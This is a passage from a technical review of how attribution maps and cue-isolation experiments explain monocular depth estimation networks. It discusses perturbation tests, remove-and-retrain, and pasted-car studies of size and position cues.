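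Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues, in *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation*, measured how much this choice matters in two recent networks, Depth Anything v1 and v2. They moved a black square of 16 by 16 pixels across each of 110 underwater photographs and recorded how every part of the depth map changed. From these records they made one map for the whole output and separate maps for regions of it, such as the fish, the seafloor or everything at a similar distance. They compared the maps by cosine similarity:

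$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{\sum_i A_i B_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

When the maps recorded only the size of each effect, the regional maps had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.93 with the map for the whole output. Two maps of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 already have a similarity of about 0.75, because neither contains negative values, so the regional maps resemble the whole-output map less than these figures suggest. When the maps recorded only the effects that push a region away from the camera, the similarity was between 0.47 and 0.69. A map of the whole output is therefore a poor substitute for a map of the region someone wants to know about.

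### Evidence without an outline

After choosing the wall's distance as the number to explain, an evaluator needs something to compare the map with. An outline of the wall is easy to draw, but the evidence for the wall's distance may lie outside it. In the underwater photographs, many of the most influential pixels were outside the region whose distance they affected. Fischer and colleagues also found that covering nearby regions usually affected the predictions for distant regions more than covering distant regions affected the predictions for nearby ones. The black squares they used add edges to the picture, so some of these effects may be artefacts. But if the networks do depend this much on an object's surroundings, faithful maps would score poorly on relevance mass accuracy (the share of a map's brightness inside the object's outline).

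A depth map also leaves more room for interpretation than a label does. Imagine that a network predicts the distance to a car, and that the map is bright where the car meets the road. The network could have used the car's size or its position, because both depend on this edge. If a camera with focal length $f$ is at height $h$ above a flat road, and a car of height $H$ takes up $s$ pixels vertically and meets the road $y$ pixels below the horizon, then its distance is

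$$Z = \frac{fH}{s} \quad \text{(from size)}, \qquad Z = \frac{fh}{y} \quad \text{(from position)}.$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a car 1.4 metres tall, a distance of 20 metres gives $s = 70$ and $y = 75$. If the bottom edge of the car moves down by 5 pixels and the roof stays in place, the estimated distance falls to 18.7 metres by the size rule and 18.8 metres by the position rule. The two rules respond almost equally to this edge, so a faithful map would be bright there whichever rule the network follows.

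A second bright patch on the roof would suggest the size rule, which depends on both edges, but it wouldn't prove that the network uses that rule. A network that uses only position may still need the roof to recognise the object as a car standing on the road. The map shows which pixels influence the output, but not which of their properties the network uses.

### The smallest set of pixels that preserves the depth map

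Instead of using derivatives, Hu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels from which a depth network can still produce nearly the same depth map. They trained a second network to choose the pixels. It receives a photograph and outputs a mask, with a value between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep) for every pixel. The software multiplies the photograph by the mask, passes the result to the depth network and compares the new depth map with the original one. Training changes only the mask network, to minimise

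$$\ell\big(N(I),\ N(I \otimes G(I))\big) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p} G(I)_p.$$

Here $N$ is the depth network, $I$ the photograph, $G$ the mask network and $n$ the number of pixels, and $\otimes$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term measures how much the depth map has changed, and the second is the average value of the mask. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each pixel the mask network keeps.

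When Hu and colleagues optimised each mask directly, without a second network, the masks were noisy and hard to interpret. They also tried the opposite objective, finding the pixels whose removal damages the depth map most, but got no useful results.

For one of the networks, the researchers also rounded the masks so that every pixel was either kept or removed, and measured the network's error against the true distances in the NYU photographs of rooms.

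| $\lambda$ | Pixels kept | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 0.56 metres |
| 1 | 92% | 0.57 metres |
| 3 | 59% | 0.67 metres |
| 5 | 36% | 0.76 metres |
| 6 | 22% | 0.88 metres |

Hu and colleagues chose $\lambda = 5$ for the rest of their analysis. They describe the accuracy from a sparse set of pixels as similar to that from the whole photograph. This seems generous for $\lambda = 5$, where the error is more than a third larger, but the network clearly retains much of its ability to estimate depth with almost two thirds of the pixels missing.

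In indoor scenes, the masks kept some edges and dropped others, largely regardless of their strength. In one room, the mask omitted a strong edge at the bottom of a cabinet and kept a much weaker one where the cabinet met the wall. In another, it kept the faint lines where the floor met a bed. The masks tended to cover the inside of small objects, such as chairs and tables, as well as their boundaries.

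In the KITTI street scenes, the region around the vanishing point (where the parallel edges of the road appear to meet) was bright in every photograph. One mask included a guard rail on the left but not the white line on the road, although both have strong edges. A viewer would probably have accepted the line as evidence too, since it follows the road into the distance.

The learned masks are more than edge maps, because depth predictions were less accurate when Hu and colleagues used an edge detector's output as the mask instead. This partly answers the worry that a plausible map may come from the photograph alone. The masks also changed with the depth network's training, covering more of the objects' surfaces when training penalised errors in surface slope as well as distance.

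The masks for four different depth networks looked much alike, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that their method is stable. The similarity could also come from the mask network, which had the same design and training photographs each time. A randomisation test, in which a mask network is trained for a depth network with scrambled weights, would help distinguish these two explanations.

Another concern is that the shape of the mask could pass on information that the remaining pixels don't contain, because the mask network receives the whole photograph when it selects which pixels to keep. For example, a mask that keeps all of a chair's pixels leaves a chair-shaped patch on a blank background. The depth network may get some of its information from the patch's outline, which the mask network partly determined. Hu and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened.

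They present most of their interpretations of the masks as conjectures. They suggest that the networks recognise small objects and use their size to infer distance, which would explain why the masks fill in the objects. But they note that the pressure to keep few pixels may be partly responsible. A filled-in chair would also be consistent with a network that uses texture or position. They offer two explanations for the vanishing point, both consistent with the masks. It may be a strong cue to the layout of the road, or the networks may give weight to distant regions because training penalises the large errors that occur there.

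### Altering the most and least relevant pixels

Cirillo and colleagues' perturbation test doesn't require anyone to know where the evidence should be. They tested explanations of two networks that contain transformers, PixelFormer and METER. A transformer splits a picture into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, using weights called attention. PixelFormer is a large transformer network, and METER is a small hybrid for devices with limited computing power.

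For each network, they compared three kinds of attribution map. Gradient maps and integrated gradients both explained the mean depth, and integrated gradients used a black baseline. The third method, attention rollout, combines the attention weights from successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributed. It doesn't use the output's gradient, so it doesn't explain the mean depth or any other particular number.

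The test ran on the 654 NYU test images and had four steps.

1. Rank the pixels of a photograph by their values in the attribution map.
2. Alter the highest-ranked 1%, 5% or 10% of the pixels. In a separate copy, alter the same number of the lowest-ranked pixels.
3. Run the depth network on both copies.
4. Measure how far each new depth map is from the original prediction, as a root mean square error. Call the error $r$ for the most relevant pixels and $i$ for the least relevant ones.

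Cirillo and colleagues turned the pixels black, added random (Gaussian) noise, or applied the fast gradient sign method, an adversarial attack that shifts each pixel in the direction that, according to the gradient, will most increase the model's error.

They scored the results with three measures. The attribution success rate is the share of photographs in which $r$ is larger than $i$. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the pixels' relevance scores and the errors that result from altering them in order of relevance, so it also takes account of pixels in the middle of the ranking. Their new measure, Attribution Fidelity, uses only the two extremes:

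$$AF = \frac{r - i}{r + i}$$

It is close to 1 if the most relevant pixels matter far more than the least relevant ones, 0 if they matter equally, and negative if the order is wrong. For gradient maps of METER, with noise on 1% of the pixels, the average errors were $r = 16.20$ and $i = 5.28$. This gives $10.92/21.48$, or 0.51, compared with the reported 0.49.

The small discrepancy would be expected if the reported figure is an average of values calculated separately for each photograph. Suppose the errors are $r = 30$ and $i = 10$ in one photograph, and $r = 2$ and $i = 2$ in another. Attribution Fidelity is then 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, which average to 0.25. The average errors are 16 and 6, which give 0.45 because the photograph with larger errors counts for more.

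Sometimes the difference is large. For integrated gradients on METER, again with noise on 1% of the pixels, the average errors of 12.53 and 7.48 give a value of 0.25, but the reported value is only 0.04. The success rate was 0.51, so the most relevant pixels mattered more in only about half of the photographs. A minority of photographs with large errors probably produced the gap between the two averages.

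Attribution Fidelity depends only on the ratio of the two errors. A value of 0.5 means $r$ is three times $i$, so errors of 30 and 10 give the same score as errors of 0.3 and 0.1. A map can therefore score well even if its most relevant pixels hardly affect the depth map.

### Why the ranking of methods changes

Cirillo and colleagues conclude that gradient maps work best for METER and integrated gradients for PixelFormer. The results for 1% of the pixels suggest that the type of alteration matters more than the network.

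| | Gradient map: $r$ | $i$ | $AF$ | Integrated gradients: $r$ | $i$ | $AF$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelFormer, black | 6.61 | 3.60 | 0.23 | 7.40 | 1.85 | 0.56 |
| PixelFormer, noise | 4.97 | 1.79 | 0.40 | 4.62 | 2.29 | 0.30 |
| METER, black | 26.31 | 16.69 | 0.15 | 22.12 | 10.14 | 0.29 |
| METER, noise | 16.20 | 5.28 | 0.49 | 12.53 | 7.48 | 0.04 |

In both networks, integrated gradients does best when the pixels turn black, and gradient maps do best when the pixels receive noise. This also holds on PixelFormer at 5% and 10%. On METER, integrated gradients is barely ahead under black masks at 5% and falls behind at 10%.

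The most likely reason is that integrated gradients and the mask both use black as their baseline. This is an inference from the numbers, which Cirillo and colleagues don't discuss. Integrated gradients gives a nearly black pixel a score near zero, as it does the fully black parts of the black dog. Turning that pixel black hardly changes the photograph, so the test confirms that the pixel is irrelevant.

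The errors fit this account. On METER, blackening the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest did less damage than blackening those the gradient map ranked highest (22.12 against 26.31). Integrated gradients still scored better overall because blackening its lowest-ranked pixels did much less damage (10.14 against 16.69). Under noise, which affects dark and bright pixels alike, its lowest-ranked pixels did more damage than the gradient map's in both networks. This account assumes that the lowest-ranked pixels have scores near zero. If the software kept the signs of the scores, those pixels would have large negative scores instead, and the results would need a different explanation.

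The three-pixel model from the start of this report shows the same effect exactly. Its weights are 1, 4 and −2, and its pixels have brightness 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3.

| Change in the score | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel turns black | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Brightness changes by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Integrated gradients with a black baseline ranks the pixels, by the size of their attributions, in the same order as the first row, and the gradient map ranks them in the same order as the second. If the most and least relevant pixels turn black, the Attribution Fidelity is 0.38 for integrated gradients and −0.38 for the gradient map. If their brightness changes by 0.1 instead, it is −0.60 for integrated gradients and 0.60 for the gradient map. Neither method misrepresents the model, because integrated gradients correctly predicts the effect of turning pixels black and the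 gradient map correctly predicts the effect of the change in brightness.

The ranking of methods depends on which alterations the experimenter includes. Averaged over all nine settings for PixelFormer, Attribution Fidelity is 0.28 for integrated gradients and 0.24 for gradient maps. Without the three black-mask settings, the order reverses, with averages of 0.15 and 0.23. Even with the black masks included, gradient maps have a higher average success rate, at 0.87 against about 0.80 for integrated gradients.

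The adversarial attack separates the methods least, probably because it is strong enough to disrupt the network wherever it is applied. It caused errors of 33 to 55 on PixelFormer for every method and percentage, compared with 1 to 20 for the other two alterations, and no method reached an Attribution Fidelity above 0.10.

The measures disagree most in one of these adversarial settings. For integrated gradients on PixelFormer, with 5% of the pixels altered, the faithfulness estimate was 0.93 and Attribution Fidelity was −0.01. Cirillo and colleagues treat this as a failure that the older measure misses and the new one detects. They are right that 0.93 is misleading, since the most relevant pixels did more damage in only 43% of the photographs. The faithfulness estimate also stayed between 0.87 and 0.93 in all nine settings for this method and network, while the success rate ranged from 0.41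 to 1.00. Because the estimate varied so little across such different results, it probably reflects something about the distribution of relevance scores.

But the value of −0.01 doesn't establish that the map failed either, because the test itself may have failed. The errors were 39.92 and 40.81, so the attack did nearly the same damage to both sets of pixels. With black masks on 5% of the pixels, maps from the same method had a value of 0.53.

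The results for attention rollout on PixelFormer are easier to interpret. Its Attribution Fidelity was between −0.02 and 0.06 in all nine settings, so altering the pixels it ranked most relevant had about the same effect as altering those it ranked least relevant. This is a useful negative result, and the test didn't require anyone to judge where depth cues lie.

### Missing comparisons

Cirillo and colleagues report no test with randomly chosen pixels. Their measures already have a chance level, because a random map would have an average Attribution Fidelity of about 0 and a success rate of about one half. But altering random pixels would also show whether a map succeeds mainly by finding important pixels or unimportant ones. When $r$ is 16 and $i$ is 5, for example, altering random pixels might cause an error of 6, which would mean the map has found especially important pixels. If the error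 is 15, the map has mostly found unimportant ones, and the bright areas that a viewer looks at mean little.

Comparing attribution maps with maps that ignore the network would be even more informative. An edge detector's map might well score above 0, because noise on a blank wall may affect the depth prediction less than noise on the line where the wall meets the floor. A map of the photograph's brightness could also score above 0 under black masks. An attribution method should score higher than both before anyone takes its score as evidence that its maps reflect the network.

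Another problem is that the gradient-based maps explain the mean depth, while the test measures errors over the whole depth map. In the example with the chair and the wall, changing the first pixel by 0.1 moves both distances by 0.1, for an error of 0.1. Changing the second pixel by 0.1 moves the distances by 0.3 in opposite directions, which leaves the mean unchanged but gives an error of 0.3. The gradient map of the mean ranks the first pixel higher, so its Attribution Fidelity is $(0.1 - 0.3)/(0.1 + 0.3)$, or −0.5, a bad score for a map that is perfectly faithful to the mean. Measuring the change in the mean would remove this problem, and so would computing the maps for a quantity that depends on the whole depth map.

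### Pictures unlike anything in training

A photograph with thousands of black dots is unlike any the network was trained on. The network's output may change because the dots removed information or simply because the picture is strange. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. One network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a constant colour. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there but the original network could not use it.

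Their proposed solution, remove and retrain (ROAR), has the following steps.

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in all of them with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs. The lower the accuracy, the better the map is supposed to be.

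The new network is trained on pictures with blanked-out pixels, so such pictures are no longer unlike its training data. On this test, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on three collections of photographs, and no better than an edge detector. Two methods that compute gradient maps for noisy copies of a picture, then take either the average of the squared maps or the variance of the maps, did far better than random. Without retraining, all the basic methods had seemed to work.

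Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports ROAR results only for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures, because of the computation required. Repeating Cirillo and colleagues' comparison this way, with three methods, three percentages and five repetitions, would require 45 new networks for each design and each way of altering the pixels, not counting a random control.

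A deeper problem is that the test measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which is different from the network the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. When accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a depth network relies on the line where the wall meets the floor, and a faithful map highlights that line. The test removes the line from every photograph, but the retrained network could learn to use the line at the ceiling instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, so the faithful map would score poorly.

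*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a map can also get a good score without containing any information about the network. In its example, each picture has two pixels, and the correct label always equals the first one. A map that highlights the first pixel for every network, including those that ignore it, gets the best possible ROAR score, because a new network can't learn the label once that pixel is removed. The test measures how much information about the correct label remains in the data, not what a particular network used.

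Song and colleagues confirmed the problem on real photographs by blurring attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant that reduces the artefacts of removal, in 78 of 81. This is probably because the test removes whole areas instead of scattered pixels when the map is blurred. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a new network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. They found no consistent benefit from blurring for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

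For transformers, experimenters can sometimes avoid both the strange pictures and the retraining. In their study of breast MRI, Poolpol and colleagues removed patches by attention masking, which blocks the chosen patches from the network's calculations and leaves the rest of the scan unaltered. They compared this with replacing patches with a fixed value. The table gives the network's average confidence as they removed more of the scan in the order set by each map. Lower values are better.

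| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value far darker than anything in the scans | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in each scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With the extremely dark value, all the methods were within about 0.01 of a random order, probably because the artificial patches disrupted the network wherever they were. The same maps were clearly better than random with attention masking. A perturbation test that shows no difference between methods may therefore be flawed.

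Attention masking could suit depth networks made entirely of transformer layers. In a hybrid such as METER, the convolutional layers would still process the masked patches unless the experimenter also changed those layers. A transformer may also behave unusually when patches are missing if it was never trained that way, so the method reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

### Current practice for networks with an output at every pixel

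Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, raises some of the same problems as depth estimation. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* that researchers still judge attribution maps for these networks almost entirely by appearance. Their benchmark tests the maps on three network designs and two collections of photographs with outlined objects.

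They explain one region at a time. Their number is the average probability that the network gives to the correct class inside an object's outline, which they call $s$. The test then replaces the 20% of pixels in the outline that the map ranks highest with an average value and measures the relative fall:

$$\text{target deletion drop} = \frac{s(\text{original}) - s(\text{altered})}{s(\text{original})}$$

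If the average probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the relative drop is 0.25. The benchmark uses the same number for the maps and the test, so it avoids the mismatch in the depth study. It doesn't retrain the networks, so the objection about unfamiliar pictures still applies, and it has no random ranking for comparison.

The most faithful maps by this measure came from covering squares of a grid and recording how much $s$ fell. The method and the test both cover pixels and measure $s$, so part of the advantage may come from that similarity, as with integrated gradients and black masks. The best gradient method was faster, and its maps changed less when Sakib and colleagues slightly altered the photograph. But stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an edge detector's output would be stable too. A combination of the two kinds of map beat both gradient methods on target deletion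 in every run.

The benchmark also measures leakage, penalising a map if removing its highest-ranked pixels outside the outline changes $s$. Sakib and colleagues regard this sensitivity as undesirable, but even in segmentation it can come from the network itself, which might recognise boats by the water around them. For depth, the surroundings are often legitimate evidence, and the floor in front of a wall may be the best guide to the wall's distance. Someone adapting the benchmark to depth could replace $s$ with the average distance of a region, but would have to remove pixels from the whole photograph and drop the leakage penalty.

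Even with the right number, suitable replacement pixels and a random control, removing pixels would not show how the network estimated the distance to the car. Covering the patch where the car meets the road hides the car's lower edge, which changes both its visible height and the position of its lowest visible point. The estimate would therefore change whether the network uses size or position. To find out which it uses, an experimenter has to move the car without resizing it, or resize it without moving the point where it touches the road.

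## Changing one depth cue at a time

Resizing a car in a photograph without moving its wheels can reveal something about a depth network that an attribution map doesn't show. The experimenter starts with a hypothesis, such as "this network judges distance by apparent size", works out what the network should output for the edited photograph if the hypothesis is true, and compares that with the actual output. Because the prediction could turn out to be wrong, this tests the hypothesis without relying on an opinion about what a good explanation should look like.

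### Two ways to calculate the distance to a car

The size and position rules from the earlier car example both follow from the geometry of a level camera $Y$ metres above a flat road. The horizon is in row $y_h$ of the picture, counting from the top, and the focal length is $f$ pixels. A point that is $Z$ metres away and $D$ metres lower than the camera appears $fD/Z$ pixels below the horizon.

A car's wheels touch the road, so they are $Y$ metres lower than the camera. If the contact point is in row $y$, then $y - y_h = fY/Z$, and therefore

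$$Z = \frac{fY}{y - y_h}.$$

If the car is $H$ metres tall, its roof is only $Y - H$ metres lower than the camera. Its apparent height in the picture, $h$, is the number of rows between the roof and the wheels:

$$h = \frac{fY}{Z} - \frac{f(Y - H)}{Z} = \frac{fH}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Z = \frac{fH}{h}.$$

A network that uses the size rule, $Z = fH/h$, has to learn how tall cars are. *GVDepth* (2024), which combines both rules in one network, notes that what is learned depends heavily on the environment. The position rule works for any object that stands on the ground, but it requires flat ground, a known camera height and a known horizon, which moves up or down in the picture when the camera tilts.

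If a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels is 1.65 metres above the road, and a car meets the road 60 pixels below the horizon, the position rule gives a distance of $720 \times 1.65 / 60$, or 19.8 metres. At that distance, a car 1.43 metres tall is 52 pixels tall in the picture, so the size rule also gives 19.8 metres. The two rules give different distances only after someone edits the picture.

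| Edit | Apparent height | Contact point below horizon | Size rule | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 pixels | 60 pixels | 19.8 m | 19.8 m |
| Halve the size only | 26 pixels | 60 pixels | 39.6 m | 19.8 m |
| Move the car up only | 52 pixels | 30 pixels | 19.8 m | 39.6 m |
| Both | 26 pixels | 30 pixels | 39.6 m | 39.6 m |

The picture with the halved car has no single right answer, because it could show a car 0.715 metres tall at 19.8 metres or a normal car at 39.6 metres standing in a pit 1.65 metres deep. The network's output still shows whether it is closer to the size rule or the position rule. An answer of 23.8 metres, for example, would correspond to a weight of 0.2 on size and 0.8 on position, much like the cue weights that vision scientists measure in people.

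### Cars pasted into street scenes

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) ran this experiment in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* They tested four published networks (MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner), which had learned depth from pairs of cameras, from video, or partly from measured distances.

They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI street photographs and pasted them into free places in other KITTI photographs. A car from the lane to the left went into an empty lane to the left, so that the scene stayed plausible. They didn't know the true distance to each car, so they used its original size and position as a relative distance of 1 and increased this in steps of 0.1 up to 3. At a relative distance of $k$, the car should shrink to $1/k$ of its original size, and its contact point should move to

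$$x' = \frac{x}{k}, \qquad y' = y_h + \frac{y - y_h}{k},$$

where $x$ is the horizontal position, measured from the centre of the picture. In one set of pictures they changed both size and position, and in two others they changed only one of them. They then averaged the predicted depth over a flat part of the car's front or rear, because the length that a network assigns to the car might depend on its apparent size even if the distance doesn't.

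| What changed | Prediction of the size rule | Prediction of the position rule | Networks' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and position | Distance increases | Distance increases | Increase about correctly in three networks; LKVOLearner overestimates |
| Position only | No change | Distance increases | Increase, with slight over- or underestimates |
| Size only | Distance increases | No change | No change in any network |

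The last row rules out the size rule as these networks' only guide to distance. But the paper's statement that they "ignore" apparent size is slightly too strong. When the cars moved without shrinking, the estimates became less accurate, and MonoDepth's also became more variable, so size must have had some effect. The networks can't be using a fixed weighted average of the two rules, because then changing the size alone would also have changed the estimate.

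Most viewers would probably have guessed that the networks used size, since a half-size car looks like a car further away. An attribution map that was bright all over the car would have seemed to confirm that guess. Van Dijk and de Croon call the networks' lack of response to size their most surprising result. They also cite an experiment in which the apparent size of cubes influenced people's distance judgements, even though people didn't know the cubes' true size and had other cues. Hu and colleagues had similarly guessed from their masks that different networks, used on indoor scenes, infer distance from the size of small objects.

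Mortimer (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the experiment with DPT, a depth network that contains a transformer. Changing the car's size alone still did not make its estimates increase properly. But DPT relied less on the contact point than MonoDepth did, and the car's size helped make its estimates more accurate when both cues changed together. DPT had also trained on a large mixture of photographs from many cameras before its final training on KITTI, and Mortimer points out that this, rather than the transformer, could explain the differences.

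### Moving the camera

To apply the position rule, a network needs the position of the horizon. It could find the horizon in each photograph or use the same row every time. In KITTI, the horizon is nearly always in the same row because the camera is fixed to the car.

Van Dijk and de Croon used the predicted depth of the road to measure how closely MonoDepth follows the horizon. The position rule can also be written as $1/Z = (y - y_h)/(fY)$, so on a flat road the inverse of the distance increases linearly from the horizon downwards. They fitted a line to MonoDepth's output, extended it to the row where the inverse distance is zero, and compared that row with the horizon measured by the laser scanner. Plotting the estimated horizon against the measured one would give a slope of 1 if the network followed the horizon perfectly and 0 if it used a fixed horizon. Over 1,892 measurements, the slope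 was 0.60, with a correlation of 0.50.

The slope alone is weak evidence, because the horizon in these photographs varied by only about 10 pixels either way, and errors in the scanner's horizon would also lower the slope. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore cropped the photographs at different heights, which shifts the horizon by a known amount of up to 30 pixels. All four networks followed the shift, but not completely. In an earlier preprint, they give a slope of 0.71 for MonoDepth. Every network also underestimated the tilt in crops tilted by up to 10 degrees. Mortimer found that DPT followed the shifted horizon better than MonoDepth.

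In the worked example, if the camera tilts so that the whole scene moves down by 10 pixels, the wheels are still 60 pixels below the true horizon. If a network's estimate of the horizon moves by only 6 pixels, it measures 64 pixels and puts the car at 18.6 metres instead of 19.8. Van Dijk and de Croon found that the predicted distances to obstacles changed with the height of the crop, although the true distances had not changed.

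Changing the camera's height is another way to test the same rule. When the camera is raised, the point where a car touches the road appears lower in the picture, though the distance to the car stays the same. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the driving simulator CARLA to test GUP Net, a network that locates cars in three dimensions. They trained it with the camera at one height and tested it at others.

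| Change in camera height | Mean error in depth |
|---|---|
| 0.70 metres lower | +0.53 metres |
| None | +0.03 metres |
| 0.76 metres higher | −0.63 metres |

The errors are in the directions the position rule predicts for a network that still assumes the old camera height, but they are much too small for that to be the only rule GUP Net uses. If the camera started at 1.65 metres, raising it by 0.76 metres would make a network that used only the position rule place the car at 13.6 metres instead of 19.8. Unless CARLA's cameras are very different, GUP Net must base much of its estimate on something that doesn't depend on camera height, such as apparent size.

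Kumar and colleagues report that estimates calculated from the contact point and the new camera height are wrong in the opposite direction, and that averaging the two kinds of estimate makes the detector more robust. Their proof of the opposite error leaves out the contact point's shift in the picture. When the shift is included, the position rule gives the right distance at any camera height, so the errors in their experiments probably have another cause, such as a misplaced contact point.

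Some changes to the camera affect neither cue. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) includes a dolly zoom, which moves the camera backward or forward and changes its focal length to keep an object about the same size in the picture. If the focal length and the distance in the worked example both double, the car still takes up 52 pixels and its wheels are still 60 pixels below the horizon. A network that uses the old focal length would estimate 19.8 metres by either rule, when the true distance is 39.6 metres. But the background changes, so a network that uses it might detect the change.

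### Fridges, dogs and shadows

A network that uses the position rule shouldn't need to recognise an object to locate it. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this by pasting a fridge and a dog into street scenes. MonoDepth often missed these objects, and its depth map showed flat road in their place. But it detected some invented shapes with unfamiliar textures, and the distances it estimated for them seemed to depend on where their lower edges were.

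To find out what the fridge and the dog lacked, van Dijk and de Croon changed one property of the pictures at a time. Removing all colour raised the absolute relative error only slightly, from 0.124 to 0.130. Replacing every object with a flat patch in the average colour of its class, which also removes texture, raised it to 0.244. They then removed parts of a car. MonoDepth still detected it without its interior, but without the bottom edge it detected only the two sides, as separate thin objects.

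The bottom edge of a car in KITTI almost always includes a dark shadow. Van Dijk and de Croon varied the brightness and thickness of this edge on an artificial shape in 60 street scenes. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the average distance estimate was within 10% of the estimate for a realistic, fully textured shape. A white edge didn't work, though its contrast with the road was about as strong. When they added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

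A viewer would probably approve an attribution map that was bright along the bottom of a car, but would have no reason to expect a fridge to disappear from the depth map just because it had no shadow.

DPT doesn't have this weakness. In Mortimer's test, it detected the fridge without a shadow, and adding one made no noticeable difference. When Mortimer pasted in only the interior of a car, both networks placed it 2 to 4 metres further away than the whole car. The position rule predicts this kind of error, because the interior's lower edge is higher in the picture than the car's. Cutting 8 pixels off the bottom of the car in the worked example would increase its estimated distance from 19.8 to 22.8 metres.

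### One cue on its own

The pasted cars show what a network does when two cues disagree. Another experiment removes every cue except one to test whether the network can use that cue at all. Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*, did this for relative size with 23,800 computer-generated pictures of black cylinders on a white background. They tested several versions of DenseDepth, Monodepth2 and MiDaS.

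On average, about 77% of the predicted depths were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. The three best versions of MiDaS reached 85%. Arampatzakis and colleagues call the study preliminary. The percentages are hard to interpret because they stretched and shifted each prediction to fit the true depths before scoring it, and they give no score for a network that ignores size. A network that predicted the same distance for two cylinders would still score well whenever the true distances were similar.

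Comparing the two versions of DenseDepth is more informative. The version trained on indoor photographs did well, but the version trained on KITTI was among the worst, so the training pictures affect whether a network learns this cue. Van Dijk and de Croon had left open whether their four networks relied on position because of their training data or because of the design of convolutional networks. The DenseDepth result is some evidence that the training data was the reason.

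Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, isolated more cues. Each of their scenes contains five objects of the same kind, one of them nearer or further than the rest. They chose the odd object's true size and the camera's position so that all five seemed to be at the same distance, then added cues back. For example, raising the camera adds height in the picture as a cue, and moving it sideways makes some objects partly hide others. They mainly tested models that answer questions about pictures, which performed at chance level, and compared them with a small version of Depth Anything V2. The table shows how often its depth map put the odd object on the correct side of the others in the rendered scenes.

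| Cue in the picture | Correct order |
|---|---|
| None | 51.8% |
| Height in the picture | 99.4% |
| Relative size | 90.8% |
| Familiar size | 59.0% |
| Haze | 58.5% |
| Focus blur | 55.7% |
| Texture | 54.3% |
| Light and shadow | 51.2% |
| One object partly hiding another | 47.0% |

The network can still use position, but here it could use relative size nearly as well. This doesn't contradict the experiment with pasted cars, because Depth Anything V2 is a much newer network, position gave no conflicting information in these pictures, and there were four similar objects to compare.

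The last row shows that overlap didn't help this network at all when it was the only depth cue in the picture. This would surprise most viewers, because people can tell immediately that a box partly hidden by another is further away, and they would find an attribution map that highlighted the overlap very convincing.

A comparison with *DepthCues* (2024) shows the value of isolating cues. *DepthCues* tested 20 vision models on six cues, using mostly natural photographs. Liu and colleagues labelled 100 of its images by hand and found that most contained several cues at once. In *DepthCues*, models that did well with relative size also tended to do well when objects hid each other, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.07 in the isolated scenes, although a different set of models was tested on them.

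Other experiments made the cues conflict. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked 11 models that accept both pictures and text which of two objects was closer. In rendered scenes, one model was right 94.4% of the time when size and vertical position agreed with the true depth, 50.2% when size was misleading, and 42.8% when position was misleading. Position had the larger effect in eight of the 11.

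Everyday photographs may contribute to the models' preference. In a collection of indoor scenes, Zou and Marttinen found that the lower of two objects was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, while the larger was closer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. They caution that this doesn't prove where the preference comes from.

### The same view with and without objects

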